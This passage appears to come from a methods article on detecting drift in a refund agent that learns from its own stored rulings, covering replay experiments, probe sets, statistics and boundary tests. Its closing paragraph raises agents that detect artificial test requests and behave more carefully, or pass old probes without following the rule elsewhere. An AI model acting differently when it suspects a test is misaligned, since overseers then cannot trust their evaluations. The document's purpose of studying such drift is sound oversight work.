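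Averaging can hide a serious change. If the measures for similarity of outputs, choice of tools and human intervention all fall to 0 while the other nine stay at 1, the index is exactly 0.75, which isn't low enough to trigger an alarm. The index also doesn't show whether the agent has become more lenient or more strict. Most of its measures compare different cases from different periods, so a run of customers with good excuses could look like drift.

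### Designs to borrow from

Tests of agents' skills already contain most of the parts that a study of drift needs. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, kept the model fixed while trading agents learned from five simulated episodes. After each episode they tested a read-only copy of the agent's memory on separate tasks. They also repeated the tests with the memory switched off, which gives the effect

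average score with the memory − average score without it

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the same test task throughout long sequences of coding or tool-use tasks, and never lets the test's results update the agent's memory. A test case used this way is called a *probe*. The study ran 50 sequences for each type of task and history, five times each.

Both studies measured success at a task, not how far an agent stretches a rule. They measured forgetting as the size of any decline and counted improvements as zero. Chance alone produces some declines, so this measure is positive even when nothing has changed. In the trading tests, even the agent that stored nothing did worse on 23.6% of repeated tests. Lin and colleagues subtract this baseline, but a study of drift can avoid the problem by adding up signed changes, so that random rises and falls cancel.

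### A full experiment

The shop could test its agent by replaying old requests:

1. A researcher takes 1,000 past requests from a period when the policy didn't change, and removes their outcomes. A separate set of 200 requests serves as the probe set.
2. The researcher fixes the model version, instructions, search program, embedding model and sampling settings. If a judge decides which rulings enter the record, it has to stay fixed too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a benchmark can record every update and still miss drift if the criterion for selecting updates has changed.
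3. The agent decides the 1,000 requests one at a time and stores its rulings as usual.
4. At the start and after 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 rulings, the program copies the record and puts the probes to the agent with that copy. Each probe gets two separate answers.
5. The program discards the copy along with the answers. This matters even if the agent never stores a probe, because some memories count how often they retrieve an entry and later delete entries on that basis.
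6. The researcher repeats the whole process ten times for each of three case orders: original, reversed and one fixed shuffle.

At each checkpoint, the agent answers the probes with four versions of the record.

| Record | What a comparison with the agent's own rulings tests |
|---|---|
| Own rulings | (the starting point for the comparisons) |
| Corrected rulings | Whether the agent's errors changed its decisions |
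| Another run's rulings | Whether this particular history mattered |
| No rulings | Whether the accumulated record mattered at all |

The corrected version needs only one set of human-reviewed verdicts for all 30 runs, because every run decides the same 1,000 requests. Reviewers can leave the agent's ruling in place where either answer was permissible. If the drift persists after the correction, rulings that broke no rule are enough to produce it, as in the bank's decision to block a second payment. Replacing stored outputs with correct ones was also the most informative test of error propagation in the driving experiments.

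Corrected records and records from other runs also control for the amount of text. An agent may answer differently just because it has more to read, so Dabas and colleagues subtracted the effect of neutral memories from that of biased ones. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar control on questions for which a change of order had displaced the one stored conversation that supported the right answer. Restoring that conversation raised accuracy from 21% to 88%, while an unrelated record raised it only to 28%, with total length held constant.

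*Layered Mutability* (2026) notes that clearing an agent's memory and restoring its original prompt gives zero drift by construction, apart from sampling noise, because a fixed model then receives the same input as it did at the start. So if an agent tested with an empty record answers differently in June than in January, by more than sampling noise, something other than the record has changed. For example, the provider may have updated the model without notice.

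Reordering should change when the agent processes a request but not the dates or facts within it. Some requests, such as a complaint that refers to an earlier refund, can't be moved freely. Xu and colleagues had language models check each question twice, independently, and kept it only if the models judged both times that its correct answer would be the same in any processing order. The shop could screen its requests in a similar way.

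Recent cases can also have a temporary effect. When Yang and colleagues gave agents five helpful tasks followed by five unhelpful ones, five of the eight agents lost part of their initial gain. When the unhelpful tasks came first, seven of the eight recovered. The shop could add the same 20 ordinary requests to the end of every sequence and test the agent again. If a difference disappears after those requests, it was probably a recency effect rather than a lasting change in practice.

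The replay can't capture any drift caused by customers responding to the agent's new leniency with later requests, because the requests in an old file are already fixed. Studying that response would require simulated customers or a controlled trial with real ones.

### Three quantities to report

Let pₜ(x) be the share of approvals for probe x after t rulings. The most direct quantity is the signed change from the start:

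change = average of [pₜ(x) − p₀(x)]

The average covers all probes and runs, and a positive value means more approvals. The average should come with a count of the probes that moved in each direction, because ten new approvals and ten new refusals would average to zero.

Path dependence can be measured by how much approval rates differ across the three orders. For each probe, the researcher subtracts the lowest of the three approval rates from the highest, then averages these differences over all probes. Some difference would appear by chance even if order didn't matter. To estimate how much, the researcher repeatedly assigns the 30 runs to three groups at random and recalculates the average difference each time.

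This calculation has to start with individual probes because averages can hide large differences. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a memory kept only the three most recent records. Reversing the processing order made answers disagree 49 percentage points more often than repeating the questions with the same memory did. Accuracy changed by less than three points because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

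The remaining quantity is the effect of an agent's own rulings over another run's. With a fixed model, giving run A the record from run B makes A behave like B. The comparison therefore needs no extra tests, but a signed average over all such swaps is always zero, since whatever A gains B loses. A better measure is how often the two runs disagree beyond ordinary inconsistency, as in Xu and colleagues' comparison of orders:

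own-record effect = disagreement between runs − disagreement within runs

For a yes-or-no decision, the rate of disagreement between two runs minus the average rate within a run equals (p_A − p_B)², where p_A and p_B are the two runs' chances of approval. Suppose run A approves a probe 90% of the time and run B approves it 30% of the time. Their answers disagree 66% of the time, while two answers from the same run disagree 30% of the time on average. The difference is 0.36, or 0.6².

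If both runs handled the cases in the same order, any difference between their records must be due to chance. The three quantities then help distinguish kinds of drift.

| What happened | Average signed change | Spread across orders | Own-record effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs became more lenient | Positive | Small | Small |
| The order decided the outcome | Often near zero | Large | Small |
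| Early chance decided the outcome | Near zero | Small | Large |

An own-record effect near zero doesn't rule out drift. If every run becomes lenient to the same extent, swapping their records makes no difference.

### How many probes and runs are enough

The simulated refund desk had only ten test queries, so one changed answer moved its unsafe rate by ten percentage points.

Suppose the approval rate rises from 10% to 16%. With n independent probes at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is

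√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / n]

With 200 probes at each checkpoint, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the rise is about 1.8 standard errors. That is below the usual threshold of about two, so the rise could still be due to chance. With 800 probes, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points and the same rise is about 3.6 standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

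This formula assumes different probes at each checkpoint. If the agent sees the same 200 probes both times, a paired analysis should look only at the answers that changed. Let b be the number of probes that changed from refusal to approval and c the number that changed from approval to refusal. A standard test, McNemar's, uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A rise from 20 approvals to 32 can give very different results:

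| New approvals | New refusals | z |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 18 | 1.7 |

In the first row, every change went in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance. In the last row, 48 answers changed, so a net gain of 12 is less surprising. Treating the two sets as independent would have hidden this difference, because the overall rates are identical in all three rows.

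Repeating a probe shows how much chance affects the answers to that request, but learning about other requests takes more probes. Four answers to each of 200 probes therefore give a better estimate for those 200 requests but aren't equivalent to 800 probes. Lin and colleagues tested one saved memory 50 times on each of two trading tasks. On one task, the agent usually did better with the memory than without one, but it did worse in 14% of the repeats. On the other, it did worse in 96% of them, even though the same learning method had a positive average across tasks of that type.

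All the probes in one run also depend on the same record. An odd refund near the beginning could change dozens of answers at once. If answers within a run have a correlation of only 0.02, 200 probes provide about as much information about runs in general as 40 independent ones. The calculation is

200 / (1 + 199 × 0.02) ≈ 40

Adding probes to one run gives stronger evidence that the run changed, but it does little to show that the agent tends to change. The number of runs matters more for that. If each run were equally likely to drift toward leniency or strictness, all ten runs would drift the same way about 0.2% of the time, and at least eight would drift the same way about 11% of the time.

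The full experiment requires roughly 150,000 model decisions, including the requests and the tests with corrected records. A team with a smaller budget could use fewer checkpoints and keep the same number of runs.

Some effects may be too small to detect through success rates, even in a careful experiment. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 attempts at software tasks by agents with four memory set-ups. Success rates stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without a memory, a smaller difference than that between repeated runs without one. An AI judge's review of the attempts suggested that most retrieved entries were irrelevant and that agents did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones. Logging which rulings the agent retrieves for each probe would help the shop distinguish a harmless record from one that the search rarely finds.

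### Trends, jumps and random walks

Drift can build up gradually, arrive at once or wander, and a single comparison between the first and last checkpoints can't distinguish these patterns.

To detect a gradual trend, the researcher can fit a line to each run's approval rate and test whether the slopes tend to have the same sign. Combining all the checkpoints into one ordinary regression would overstate the evidence, because the record after 500 rulings still contains the first 250.

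A change-point test is better than a straight line at detecting a sudden jump, such as when the agent is stable for 600 rulings and then changes because of one refund. The test compares the answers before and after each possible change point and finds the largest difference. Making many comparisons makes false alarms more likely. With 19 independent comparisons at the 5% level, at least one would appear significant 62% of the time even if nothing had changed. The researcher therefore has to compare the largest observed jump with the largest jumps in simulated data without drift.

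Six checkpoints can locate a jump only roughly. If the agent never edits or deletes entries in its record, the researcher can reconstruct the record as it stood at any earlier time and run more tests around the jump. Restarting several copies of the agent from just before the jump, half with the suspected ruling and half without, would then show whether that ruling was responsible.

A random walk can look like a trend in a single run, so the test is whether multiple runs spread further apart as rulings accumulate. If the steps are independent and similar in size, the standard deviation across runs doubles between 250 and 1,000 rulings, while the average stays near its starting value. If the spread stops growing and each run keeps giving the same answers, the runs may have locked in to different practices.

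Measuring this spread takes more runs than measuring an average change. With ten runs and roughly normal results, the 95% interval for a standard deviation is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. With 30 runs it is about 0.8 to 1.3 times, so a doubling is much easier to recognise.

### Tracking where a mandate ends

A graded series of cases measures how far an agent's mandate has moved, while a set of unrelated probes may show only that the agent has become more lenient. Each series changes one feature, such as the number of days since delivery, and keeps the customer, product and excuse the same. The cases range from clearly inside the policy to clearly outside it.

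Suppose the agent answers one such series many times at two checkpoints:

| Days since delivery | Approved at the start | Approved after 500 rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 33 | 70% | 95% |
| 35 | 45% | 80% |
| 37 | 20% | 55% |
| 40 | 5% | 25% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% |

The point at which the agent approves half of the requests has moved from between days 34 and 35 to between days 37 and 38, or about three days later. A common way to estimate it is to fit the curve

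P(approve on day d) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − b) / s))

Here b is the boundary and s describes how gradual the change is. A rise in b means the mandate has widened in this direction. If s falls while b stays the same, the agent has become more decisive without becoming more generous overall.

The cases at each end are checks. If the agent starts refusing requests made on day 25 or approving requests made on day 60, the problem may be a general change in its behaviour rather than a small movement of the boundary. Each series also needs several versions with different products and wording, or the result may depend on one odd phrase.

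A mandate has more than one boundary, and each could be tested with its own series of cases. For the refund agent, one series could vary the delay, another the price, and a third how much control the customer had over the delay. For the third, several managers would have to rank the customers' excuses by degree of control without seeing the agent's answers. The agent may become more generous about delays and stricter about expensive items, so combining the series into one score would hide both changes.

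An agent that copies its nearest precedent may not have a single boundary between approving and refusing. It might approve requests from days 36 and 41 but refuse one from day 38 because it once refused a similar customer. A smooth curve would hide this, so the researcher should also count how often the answer switches along the series, much as Callander and Clark count cut-points in legal doctrine.

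To see how the change spreads, researchers can compare series that resemble stored rulings with series that don't. If the boundary moves only for customers whose neighbours took their parcels, the agent is probably copying particular cases. If it moves equally for every excuse, the agent may have formed a broader rule, perhaps through a written lesson.

### Testing a model that has learned its rulings

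When training puts the rulings into a model's weights, the researcher can't delete them or swap in a different record, so each condition needs its own training run, starting from the same copy of the model.

In one condition, the model trains on its own labels and keeps producing new ones as it changes. This is the equivalent of an agent using its own record. In the corrected condition, the model trains on the same questions with reviewed answers. In another, it trains on labels from a different run. The researcher saves copies of the weights as checkpoints and repeats the training with the same questions in different orders.

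The untrained model alone is a poor control, because training can change its behaviour regardless of which answers it learns. A better control is another copy trained for the same number of steps on the starting model's labels, which are never updated. All the copies should use the same batches and training settings. If the two copies then behave differently, the likely cause is the feedback from new answers into later labels.

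The probes and close paraphrases of them have to stay out of the training data. Researchers should also test unrelated behavior, such as refusals of harmful requests, since training on one task can affect another. Cost will usually limit the number of runs. Researchers can learn more about the process from several training runs of a small model than from one run of a large model, although the result may not carry over to the larger one.

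If a system's weights and external record have both changed, their effects can be measured by testing the old and new weights with both the old and the new record. The separate effects may not add up to the total drift. For example, a new model might follow precedents more closely than the old one, so a record that was harmless with the old model could cause drift with the new one.

### Problems that a larger experiment doesn't solve

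The experiment can measure how much rulings change without judging whether the change is good. But correcting past rulings requires a standard, and the original policy, the managers' present view and the correct answer can differ. The researcher should choose the standard before seeing the results, and separately report any probes for which the standards give different answers. If either answer to a probe is permissible, a change from one to the other should count as drift but not as an error.

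Managers' judgements can also change during the study. To limit this, reviewers could assess early and late decisions together without knowing their dates. They could also reassess some of the original probes to check whether their own boundary had moved.

Telling harmful drift from improvement requires information from outside the loop. Lam and colleagues call distinguishing drift from a legitimate update an open problem, and warn that strict checks could prevent a memory from accepting even a customer's new address. Knowing the source of each memory entry helps to tell them apart. If the agent became more accurate because the courier supplied proof of late deliveries, removing that proof should reverse the improvement, while removing the agent's own rulings should make little difference. If removing the rulings reverses the improvement instead, the agent has drifted in a useful direction.

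A low drift score can also come from rigidity. Lin and colleagues changed the market pattern that their trading agents had learned, then gave the agents two chances to adapt. No method showed a statistically reliable improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. The shop could add a similar stage by extending the refund period from 30 to 45 days after the last checkpoint. A good agent should move its boundary to match the new policy, even if it refused similar requests under the old one.

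Model updates can interrupt a long study. The simplest solution is to keep using one version, but the provider may withdraw it. Before switching, the shop should test both the old and new versions with an empty record and with the current record. Otherwise, a change in the new model's basic leniency would look like a jump caused by the latest rulings.

Probes can also become recognisable. A fixed model that never stores them can't recognise them from earlier runs, but it may still detect that a request looks artificial and behave more carefully. Training makes the problem worse, because the probes may enter the training data through logs or published tests. Natural wording helps, and so does replacing half of the probes at each checkpoint with new ones of similar difficulty. If the old probes show no change while the new ones show growing leniency, the agent may have learned how to answer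 the old probes without following the rule elsewhere.
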